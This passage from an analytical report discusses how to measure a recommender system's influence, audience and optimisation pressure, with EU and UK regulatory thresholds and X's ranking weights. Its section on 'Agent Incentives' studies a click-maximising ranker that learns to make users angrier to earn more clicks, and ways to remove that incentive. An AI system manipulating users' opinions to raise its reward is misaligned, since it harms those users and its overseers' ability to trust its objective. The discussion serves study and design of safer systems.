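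If the ranker had treated everyone equally during those 50 rounds, a large boost is easy to detect, and the favoured accounts get about four times the exposure they would get in chronological order. If the ranker had applied the same boost all along, the comparison shows no amplification, because users already follow the favoured accounts and the chronological feed shows them just as often. The simulation is very simple, and real people don't follow accounts at random. Still, it seems right that the chronological baseline hides more of a ranker's influence the longer the ranker has been biased.

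A recent audit of X probably has some of this problem. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts controlled by AI agents for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. They found more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological Following feed, which served as the baseline. But the agents could follow accounts whose posts they saw in the ranked feed, so the ranker may have influenced what appeared in the Following feed too. That influence is probably modest over 24 days.

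A rater should choose a baseline that fits the decision. An engineer deciding whether to release an update needs the previous version as the baseline, and a regulator deciding whether platforms should offer a feed without profiling needs that feed as the baseline. When comparing several platforms, it matters most to use the same kind of baseline for all of them. If two baselines are equally defensible, it's better to report the results from both than to defend one.

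### Influence and responsibility

Someone could accept the figure of 2,000 and still attribute those signatures to the people who signed. They read the petition and agreed with it, and nobody forced them. The law often treats another person's free, deliberate act as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. There is also a good practical reason for this, because a platform that was held responsible for everything its users did after reading a post would have a strong incentive to hide anything contentious.

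This argument doesn't suit a measure of influence because it isn't about causation. Each of the 2,000 people signed freely, and none of them would have signed with the other feed. A platform that runs experiments may even know in advance that a change to its ranking will add about 2,000 signatures, without knowing whose. "They chose to" is a weaker defence for that platform than for someone who puts up a poster with no idea who will read it.

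Holding the platform partly responsible for a false rumour also doesn't excuse the person who passed it on, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Chan and colleagues separate a system's agency from the question of who should answer for it, and they compare companies that deploy such systems to employers who are liable for negligent hiring.

The amount of influence a recommender has can be unrelated to how much blame anyone deserves. If a ranker puts a flood warning at the top of the feed and 50,000 people leave in time, it has had a large influence and nobody deserves blame. A platform that tries to bury a candidate's posts and fails deserves blame even though it had almost no influence. Whether people welcome the influence also matters. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) therefore counts a topic as amplified if people who get little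 value from it systematically consume it. This definition is useful for judging harm, but a ranker that changed millions of votes by showing people posts they loved would score low under it.

Users' free choice is a reasonable argument for assigning a recommender system less blame, especially when the users are well-informed adults, but a poor one for recording its influence as zero. A rater should measure how much the system changes what users do, and assess blame in a separate part of the assessment.

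### When a ranker gains by changing opinions

The difference rule tells a rater how much a ranker changes people, but not whether changing them helps the ranker to meet its objective. This matters because a ranker that gains from shifting opinions will probably do more of it as it improves. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study the question with causal influence diagrams. A diagram of this kind has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and further nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Their example is a recommender whose reward is clicks:

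original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

Posts also affect clicks directly, because people click on some posts more than others whatever their opinions.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on something when controlling it is a useful means to the reward. The incentive exists when, for every best strategy the system could adopt, the expected reward would change if the system's decision could affect that thing and nothing else. Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. "Influenced opinions" lies on such a path, but "original opinions" doesn't, because the posts a system shows can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

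In a made-up example, a ranker fills one user's feed with 100 posts a week for two weeks, and must choose either calm posts or angry posts for the whole period. The user initially clicks on 20% of calm posts and 15% of angry ones. A week of angry posts makes the user angrier, and in the second week they click on 40% of angry posts.

| Feed | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total | Total if opinions stayed the same |
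|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Angry | 15 | 40 | 55 | 30 |

A ranker that maximises total clicks chooses the angry feed, even if nobody told it to anger the user. That feed earns 55 clicks, but it would earn 30 if the user's opinion didn't change, so 25 of its clicks depend on making the user angrier.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the ranker for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. If that model describes the user as they were at the start, it predicts 40 clicks for the calm feed and 30 for the angry one, so the ranker chooses calm posts. The diagram no longer has an arrow from influenced opinions to the reward, so the ranker has no incentive to change those opinions. It still has an incentive to show posts that the user would like.

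The fix works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. According to Everitt and colleagues, one way to get such a model is to train it on how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered only that post. Even then, the ranker could change opinions by accident. The incentive test does not cover side effects, so a ranker can pass it and still have a large influence.

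*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with *Agent Incentives*, replies that the diagram omits how the company obtained the user model, which is crucial. Companies commonly train such models on past users' clicks. Some of those users will already have had their angry week, so the model can learn that people click more after one. In the toy case it would then predict 55 clicks for the angry feed, and the ranker would choose that feed again. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model has learned this.

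They solve this by adding a second node for each variable, which represents the rule that produces it. One such rule is how people's opinions respond to posts. If that rule changed, past users would have clicked differently, the model would make different predictions, and training would produce a different ranker. Kenton and colleagues take this kind of adaptation as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. A rater can apply a version of this test by asking whether the ranker would eventually stop showing angry posts if they stopped making people click more. The answer could be yes for a model trained on ordinary logs, but it would be no for a fixed model of the original user.

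The objection looks strong for real feeds such as LinkedIn's, which is retrained daily, but the period over which a ranker adds up its reward also matters. In the toy case, a ranker rewarded only for clicks in the first week would choose calm posts, because they would get 20 clicks instead of 15. A model that predicts only the next reaction is therefore less likely to give up clicks now to make a user more excitable later, while reinforcement learning can favor that trade. Raters should ask platforms where the training data comes from and over what period the objective counts reward.

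A diagram is mainly useful to a rater for identifying which paths need measuring, since it can't give the size of the effect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strength of different incentives and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram.

### A procedure for the rater

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, argue that any measure of amplification should specify the content, the baseline, the outcome and the time span, and should separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' behaviour. They do this last part by holding behaviour constant, because they want to isolate what the algorithm does. A rater who wants to measure influence has to let behaviour vary, since the change in behaviour is the thing to measure. With that adjustment, their list turns into a workable procedure:

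1. Name the outcome precisely enough that two people would count the same thing. Stray and colleagues prefer impressions, the number of times people see an item, because users have little control over which posts appear. For the petition, the rater needs both impressions and signatures.
2. Name the baseline feed, and say why it fits the decision.
3. Name the people, using a group that the ranking can't alter. If some of them may respond in opposite ways, report the groups separately. In the audit of X, the ranker boosted right-leaning posts for users on both sides but pushed left-leaning posts down only for right-leaning users, and a single average would have hidden this.
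4. Set the time span. Stray and colleagues note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, so a one-week test may give a different answer from a one-year test.
5. Draw the paths from the ranking to the outcome. Some people sign after seeing the petition in their own feeds, and others sign because a friend saw it and sent them the link. The second path can reach people whose own feeds never changed, which makes it a spillover.
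6. Measure the total effect once, and only then divide it among the paths.

The last step prevents double counting. Suppose the ranker adds 2,000 signatures in all. The change in people's own feeds would have been enough to produce 1,200 of them, and messages from friends would have been enough for 1,500. Adding the two gives 2,700 because it counts twice the 700 people who would have signed through either path alone.

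*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) gives a formal way to isolate the part of an effect that passes through particular people. In the petition example, the rater imagines that everyone keeps the baseline feed but friends send the messages they would have sent with the ranker running. The 1,500 extra signatures in that case are the part that passes through friends.

The rest is the number of signatures that would be lost if the ranker's change to people's own feeds had no effect. That number is 500 rather than 1,200, because messages from friends would still bring in the 700 people whom either path could reach. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proves a general result that splits an action's total effect in this way, into a part that passes through other agents and a remainder that passes through changes in their environment. The two parts,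 1,500 and 500, now add up to 2,000. Starting with people's own feeds would give 1,200 and 800, so a rater who publishes the split should also state the order. Often the logs won't show who sent a link to whom, and then the rater should report only the total of 2,000.

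## Counting the audience

A ranker's audience is easier to measure than its influence, because platforms already count their users, while measuring influence takes an experiment or a good substitute for one. The EU and the UK already use these user counts to decide which services face the strictest rules. But different ways of counting an audience can rank the same two services in opposite orders.

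### From accounts to ranked hours

The number of registered accounts is the crudest measure of an audience. It includes bots and people who signed up years ago and never came back, counts people with several accounts more than once, and leaves out anyone who reads without logging in. LinkedIn's figure of 1.2 billion members is a count of registered accounts.

Monthly active users are the people who used a service at least once in a month. This count excludes abandoned accounts, but someone who looked up a single date counts as much as someone who scrolls for two hours a day. Counting people is also difficult, as the High Court judge Johnson explained about Wikipedia's UK readers in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Bots can look like people, one person may use several devices, several people may share one, and a virtual private network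 hides which country a reader is in.

Daily active users are a better guide to habit, although a person who opens an app, reads one notification and closes it still counts in full. Multiplying daily users by the average time they spend gives hours of attention. Some of those hours have nothing to do with the ranker, such as time spent messaging a sister or searching for a bus timetable. To leave them out, the rater needs one more factor:

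ranked hours = daily users × hours per user × share of that time spent on ranked items

These two invented services have the same number of daily users:

| | Video feed | Reference site |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 400 million | 20 million |
| Monthly users | 150 million | 600 million |
| Daily users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Time per daily user | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hours of attention a day | 100 million | 8.3 million |
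| Share of time ranked | 80% | 10% |
| Ranked hours a day | 80 million | 0.83 million |

The reference site has four times as many monthly users as the video feed, but the video feed has 96 times as many ranked hours, because people stay 12 times as long and spend 8 times as much of that time on ranked items.

The ranked share is the hardest factor to define. Suppose the video feed's average user spends 30 minutes on posts from strangers, 18 minutes on posts from accounts they follow, and 12 minutes on search and messages. The ranker found the strangers' posts but only ordered the posts from followed accounts. The share is 80% if the rater counts everything the ranker ordered, but 50% if the rater counts only what the ranker found, which lowers the total to 50 million ranked hours. Either definition is reasonable, but a rater who compares platforms has to use the same one for all of them.

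It also helps to classify each item, rather than each visit, by how it reached the user. Someone might search for a video on mending a bicycle and then watch four more that play automatically. The ranker accounts for four of the five videos, even though the visit began with a search.

Users' settings are a poor substitute for this kind of record. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, describes a Dutch court case brought by the organisation Bits of Freedom over Meta's Facebook and Instagram apps. Bits of Freedom argued that the apps went back to profiled ranking when a user reopened them or moved between sections, even if the user had chosen a chronological feed. In an app that behaves like this, a person who has opted out can still spend most of their time in the ranked feed.

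Ranked hours treat all hours alike, which is an obvious weakness. A person can read a false claim about polling times in five seconds and not vote because of it, while an hour of cooking videos may affect only what they make for dinner. Ranked hours also don't measure how far the ranking departs from a baseline feed. If the video feed's ranker put every post in chronological order, it would still have 80 million ranked hours a day, but no effect relative to a chronological feed.

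### What platforms publish

Companies publish numbers of users far more readily than hours. These are some of the latest figures:

| Service | Who counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps | Daily users, worldwide | September 2026 | 3.64 billion |
| Instagram | Monthly users, worldwide | October 2025 | 3 billion |
| ChatGPT search | Monthly users, EU | Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
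| Reddit | Monthly users, EU | First half of 2026 | At most 57.2 million |
| Roblox | Monthly users, EU | Reported by August 2026 | 46.6 million |
| Wikipedia | Monthly users, UK | 2025 | About 26 million |

The first figure, 3.64 billion, comes from the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published in October. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Someone who uses WhatsApp only to message family is therefore counted, although they may never open a ranked feed.

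The same results show that exposure can grow faster than the number of users. Daily users rose by 3% in a year while the number of ads shown rose by 10%, so the average user saw roughly 7% more ads. Either people spent more time in the apps or Meta fitted more ads into each hour, but we can't tell which from the two growth rates.

On an earlier call with investors, Meta (2025) gave the Instagram figure and said its systems would make "trillions of recommendations" every day. Even 2 trillion a day would be about 550 for each of today's daily users. Meta's total includes ads, and it isn't clear whether it includes items that a user never scrolls far enough to see.

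Companies only occasionally publish the ranked share. Meta told investors in April 2024 that its AI recommended about 30% of the posts in Facebook's feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. In 2018 a YouTube executive said that recommendations drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching. These figures are old, and YouTube's is a share of time while Facebook's is a share of posts. Facebook's figure also appears to cover only posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The ranker orders the other 70% of posts too, so the share it influences is probably far higher than 30%.

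An outside rater therefore usually has a good figure for users but has to guess the time per user and the ranked share. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single number. For a feed with a billion daily users, 20 to 60 minutes each and a ranked share of 50% to 90% would give between 167 million and 900 million ranked hours a day. That range is too wide to compare two large social networks, but it clearly separates either of them from the reference site, which has less than a million.

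A rater inside the company can do much better. The platform already logs which component served each item, and often how long the item stayed on screen, so the rater mostly needs to add up the seconds for each component.

### The EU's threshold

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added three services to the list, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks from their algorithms. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported that the list now has 28 entries.

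The threshold depends only on size. A large enough service with no recommender system would qualify just as TikTok does, although some of the resulting duties would have nothing to apply to.

The EU figures above come from the companies' own disclosures, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains. The Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a whole year. Roblox is only 1.6 million above that threshold, so a slightly different method for removing bots or duplicate accounts could plausibly put it below. ChatGPT search has more than three times the required number, so no such adjustment would put it below the threshold.

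ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot on the list, and it shows how a user count depends on which parts of a system are included. The 159.1 million are people who used its search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that they are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, since many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classifies it as a search engine. It is unclear whether the duties apply to ordinary chat, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think they might, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems" and chat could count as one. A rater estimating how many people get information from ChatGPT should treat 159.1 million as a minimum.

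### The UK's thresholds and the Wikipedia case

The UK's Online Safety Act categorises services by both audience size and features. The *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026 by the communications regulator Ofcom, gives two ways to qualify for Category 1, the group with the most duties. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a content recommender system, or if it has more than 7 million users, a recommender, and a feature that lets users forward or share each other's posts.

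Ofcom had proposed these thresholds in 2024. It argued that once a service reaches about half the population, a recommender can spread a post widely without any help from users. At about a tenth of the population, the recommender may not be enough on its own, but it can still spread a post widely if users also pass it on. This seems a sensible description of how posts spread, but having a recommender is a yes-or-no condition, and the regulations define a recommender as any algorithm that affects how users may encounter one another's content.

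Wikipedia's New Pages Feed is an algorithm of that kind. It lists new articles, predicts their quality and tags those without sources so that volunteer moderators can check them. Most readers never see it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, feared that this feature and a few others would bring the site into Category 1. Wikipedia would then have to let users filter out contributions from people who hadn't verified their identity, which would be awkward because strangers edit each other's sentences. One way to avoid this was to cut the number of UK readers by about three quarters, from 26 million to roughly the 7 million threshold.

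The foundation and a volunteer editor took the government to court in 2025. Among other things, the foundation argued that the regulations should have accounted for time spent as well as user numbers. It said people in the UK spent about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours on sites owned by Meta and Alphabet. The second figure includes Google's search engine as well as YouTube, so it isn't a measure of ranked hours. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, and a monthly user count doesn't show it.

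Johnson dismissed the case that August. He acknowledged a cogent argument that it would be irrational to decide that Wikipedia's features made its content go viral, but the minister hadn't decided that, and had only set general criteria, knowing that they might catch some services they shouldn't. Officials had considered several ways to exclude Wikipedia, such as exempting charities or counting only users who interact with the recommender. They had also considered a test based on time spent viewing recommended content, but rejected it because it would be very difficult to measure. Johnson found this reasonable, and added that nobody had yet proposed a worked-out alternative.

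The judgment is a weaker argument against ranked hours than it might appear. Johnson was deciding whether a minister had acted irrationally, and avoiding irrationality is far easier than choosing the best measure. He also agreed with Wikimedia that fixed thresholds usually suit areas such as welfare benefits, where officials make a huge number of decisions, whereas fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. But Parliament had required thresholds. A rater assessing one feed doesn't have to use them and can ask for the data.

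Ofcom can also ask for data. On 30 October 2026 a court dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). Lack of access is now less of an obstacle to measuring time spent on recommended content, though measuring it across dozens of differently designed services might still be difficult.

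Wikimedia chose not to appeal, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026), but it still largely got what it wanted. In July 2026 Ofcom put eleven services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, and left Wikipedia out. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers, attributes the result to a "novel reading of the law" in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*.

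Ofcom's list of "emerging" Category 1 services gives a clue to that reading. Services on the list are close to qualifying but have no additional duties. Wikipedia is there only because its user number is at least 25.5 million (75% of 34 million). That is also well above 7 million, so Ofcom must have concluded that Wikipedia lacks either a recommender or a sharing function in the legal sense. If Ofcom later decided that Wikipedia had both, Wikipedia would enter Category 1 even if its audience had not grown.

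The rest of the register isn't settled either. Meta has appealed against the listing of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Roblox and Quora are challenging theirs, according to Biometric Update's *Meta appeals Ofcom’s categorization of Instagram, WhatsApp in effort to stall OSA*. The appeals go first to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, and Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* (2026) described them as still under way in October. An appeal suspends the relevant additional duties until it ends, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026). Many of those duties haven't begun anyway. Some applied from 10 July, but those on fraudulent advertising and users' control over what they see must wait for codes of practice, as Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* notes.

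### China's criteria

Article 23 of China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, requires regulators to grade services by their number of users, as well as by their capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise society, the type of content, the importance of the data they handle, and how far they intervene in users' behaviour. Services with the capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise society must also register their algorithms with the authorities, however many users they have.

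The criterion "how far they intervene in users' behaviour" is closer to influence than anything in the EU or UK thresholds. In principle, it would separate the video feed from the reference site and could put a small but persuasive service in a high grade. But the article gives no formula, weights or cut-offs, so two officials could grade the same feed differently without either being clearly wrong. The criterion about mobilising society also reflects a government's interest in controlling political organisation. A rater elsewhere could grade intervention without treating every service that helps people organise a protest as dangerous.

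### How good a proxy is audience?

Audience size is easy to measure, and a platform can't easily hide a hundred million users, since it sells their attention to advertisers and promotes its user numbers to investors. The number also sets a rough limit on how many people a ranker can affect directly, although people who see a post can pass it on to others who never open the app. Companies do dispute the details, as the appeals in the UK suggest, but these disputes are mostly about definitions and features. Monthly user counts are probably good enough for deciding which of hundreds of services to examine more closely.

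It is a mistake to treat a large audience as a measure of risk. Ofcom is more careful about this than the EU. When asked whether being on the register means that a service is risky, Ofcom replies that the thresholds relate only to the number of users and the service's features. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the new designations were in line with the services' "large impact on our citizens and society", although the legal test counted only how many citizens used them.

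Ranked hours solve much of the Wikipedia problem. If each of Wikipedia's 26 million UK readers spends 18 minutes a month on the site, the total is 7.8 million hours, and readers choose most of what they see. Even a ranked share of 10%, which is probably an overestimate, would give 780,000 ranked hours a month. A feed with the same number of users, each spending 20 hours a month, and a ranked share of 80% would have 416 million. But ranked hours can't distinguish between two feeds that people use for the same amount of time and that rank content very differently, and experiments suggest that large platforms do differ in their effects.

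Neither measure works well for small services. In March 2024 the British minister then in charge objected that the proposed thresholds would probably cover Amazon but leave out "small but risky services", and her successor raised the problem of suicide forums. Ofcom still can't put a service with too few users on the register, however dangerous the service is, although it can enforce the Act's general duties against it.

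Small services can matter for influence as well as for harm. A local news app might have 200,000 daily users in a city of 400,000 adults. If each user spends 30 minutes a day on the app and 90% of that time is ranked, it has 90,000 ranked hours a day. The video feed has nearly 900 times as many, but the app reaches half of the people who can vote for the city's mayor. Ofcom considered about the same share of the UK population large enough for a recommender to spread posts widely on its own. A rater should therefore report the audience both in total and as a share of the people affected by a particular decision.

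## Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system favours items that score high on its objective, compared with a baseline feed. Unlike ranked hours, it distinguishes a feed that barely changes the order of posts from one that picks ten out of thousands. It depends on how selective the system is, what it selects for and how far ahead it plans. A rater needs separate evidence on each.

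### How hard the system selects

Suppose a ranker fills 10 slots from 1,500 candidates, so it keeps one post in 150. We can express this in bits, where one bit is one halving of the pool. Going from 1,500 posts to 750 takes one bit, going to 375 takes two, and going all the way down to 10 takes a little over seven:

log₂(1,500 ÷ 10) = log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2 bits

This figure assumes that the ranker keeps exactly the ten highest-scoring posts. It would be lower if the ranker instead split the 1,500 posts at random into ten groups of 150 and kept the best post from each. That would still keep one post in 150, but two of the ten best posts would often land in the same group, and only one of them could be kept. On average, only six or seven of the overall top ten would remain.

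The standard formula for keeping the best of n random draws is:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 150 this is 5.01 − 0.99, or about 4.0 nats. A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms instead of base 2. It equals about 1.44 bits, so the result is 5.8 bits.

The formula follows from ranking all posts by score and giving each a place u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A random draw is equally likely to have any value of u. The winner of n draws is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a random draw to land at u, because any of the n posts could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, and substituting it gives the formula.

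If the ranker instead keeps the overall top ten, every post it keeps comes from the top 1/150 of the line, where the ratio is 150. The average logarithm is then ln 150 nats, which is the 7.2 bits calculated earlier. The two figures differ by (n − 1)/n nats, which is always less than one.

Both of them compare the ranker with a random pick from the same pool. To compare it with an actual baseline feed, the rater needs the general formula for divergence:

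D = sum over i of p(i) × log₂[p(i) ÷ q(i)]

Here p(i) is item i's share of the ranked feed, and q(i) is its share of the baseline feed. If the ranked feed contains a post that never appears in the baseline, q(i) is zero and the divergence is infinite, which would happen constantly. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked Twitter feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Together, the two sets contained about twenty different tweets, so they hardly overlapped.

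Grouping posts into topics works better. Suppose a chronological feed is 50% news from friends, 30% how-to videos and 20% arguments, while the ranked feed is 25%, 25% and 50%. The three terms are −0.25, −0.07 and 0.66, and the divergence is about 0.35 bits.

| Measure | Toy value | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bits | 7.2 bits | Pool size and number of slots |
| Best of n | 5.8 bits | n, and candidates that are random draws from the baseline |
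| Divergence by topic | 0.35 bits | Many posts from both feeds, sorted into topics |

The third figure is much lower because it doesn't measure anything the ranker does within a topic. A ranker that always chose the angriest argument about parking could have a topic divergence of zero. Narrower topics would capture more of this, but they need more data because small samples make identical feeds look different.

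The first figure depends on where the rater starts counting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's ranking code, describes a request that gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. Narrowing 3,000 candidates to 35 takes 6.4 bits. If the rater starts from, say, 100 million recent posts, the figure is 21.4 bits. Many of the extra 15 bits probably come from removing posts that almost nobody would want in that user's feed, such as posts in languages the user can't read. A rater comparing two platforms should start from the same stage in both, preferably with posts that the user could plausibly have wanted.

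### What X's ranker selects for

A ranker's selection bits would be the same whether it sorted its candidates by kindness or by word count, so the rater also needs to know its objective. X is unusual in having published much of its own. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026), X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026.

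X's own notes list fifteen predicted reactions, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. These are some of the weights it gives:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that one particular viewer will react. It doesn't count reactions that have already happened, so people were wrong to divide the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare reactions also need large weights to matter. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, each adds 0.05 to the score. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.02.

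A rater who wants to know which reactions drive the order should therefore look at how much each term varies between candidates. A term that is the same for every post can't change the order, however large its weight. Suppose predicted likes typically differ by 5 percentage points between candidates, and predicted replies by 1 point. The like term then moves scores by 0.025 and the reply term by 0.05, so replies have twice the effect on the order even though they are much rarer. X could quickly calculate this from its logs, but outsiders can't, because they have the weights without the live predictions.

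Time spent may matter more than its weight of 0.004 a second suggests. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a post that holds someone for 30 seconds longer gains 0.12, more than it would gain from an extra 20% chance of a like. X is working on this part of the model. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, though the effect on feeds was still uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

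X then adjusts the score, multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and for replies and reposts from accounts they do. A higher score doesn't increase a post's reach proportionally. When Twitter's 2023 code included a boost for paying subscribers, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that their gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet.

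### What people click and what they say they want

An engagement objective treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more posts of the same kind, but people also reply to posts they hate. Strong selection for reactions serves users well if they usually want what they react to, so a rater's assessment depends heavily on how often they react to posts they don't want.

Milli and colleagues measured optimisation pressure for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the ranked tweets while collecting them, so that users wouldn't see them before the survey. The users then rated tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how it changed their view of the other side.

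These are the differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

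Overall, the ranker was slightly better than newest-first order at showing people what they said they wanted (+0.06), but it was worse on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and the overall improvement looks small compared with that extra time.

The researchers also built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the 10 that person most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. That is a real drawback of asking people what they want, though the test was weak. Keeping 10 tweets out of 20 is only one bit of selection, and Twitter's ranker had already chosen half of the 20. With thousands of candidates, selecting for the same objective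 might turn up civil posts from the other side, or it might produce a far more one-sided feed.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and they rated twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read a feed. Still, their judgements agreed with those of the language model GPT-4 on the overall pattern, so the result is unlikely to depend on how participants read the tweets' tone.

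*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines values instead of individual posts. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They identified each participant's own values using a list of 19, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension recorded the ranked For You feed and the Following feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

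They compared each participant's order of values with the order that the feed favoured, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). For posts by the accounts people followed, the average was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the posts that the ranker amplified, it was −0.15. The paper splits the results by party:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
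|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies had almost no connection with those values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranker learned from those replies. In their explanation, users, particularly Democrats, argue with posts they disagree with. X's model then predicts more arguing, and a heavy weight on replies brings these users more such posts. In the last public figures, reported by Social Media Today in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 versus 0.5).

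The amplification result is fairly solid. A preregistered replication found nearly the same figure for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). It is therefore safer to say that the ranker works against Democrats' stated values than that it works against everyone's. The analysis also covers only posts from followed accounts, so it doesn't show whether the posts X adds from accounts people don't follow fit their values better or worse.

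The explanation is much less certain. The data on personal engagement cover 961 labelled reactions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of reactions. If that share applies to the labelled ones, the reply figures are based on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The study is observational, and the paper says the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, goes beyond the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That could be true of some replies, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

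Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation but said it was out of date. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that attract attention by making people angry). Bier said that in July X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (2026) also dates the change to July.

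The published code only partly matches this. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which multiplies the weight by four, not fifteen. A reply to anyone else's post still counts ten times as much as a like. X seems to have kept favouring replies but changed whose posts benefit most.

The bonus could still help a lot. Suppose a friend's post has a 2% chance of a reply and a stranger's angry post has a 6% chance. If we count only the reply terms and reduce the stranger's by a quarter, the stranger's post scores 0.225 and the friend's used to score 0.10. With the bonus, the friend's post scores 0.40 and ranks higher. But someone who mostly follows politicians and journalists, few of whom follow back, would benefit little. We don't know how X defined or counted ragebait, so the order of magnitude is hard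 to assess. We would learn more from repeating the 2024 study on today's feed than from either side's argument.

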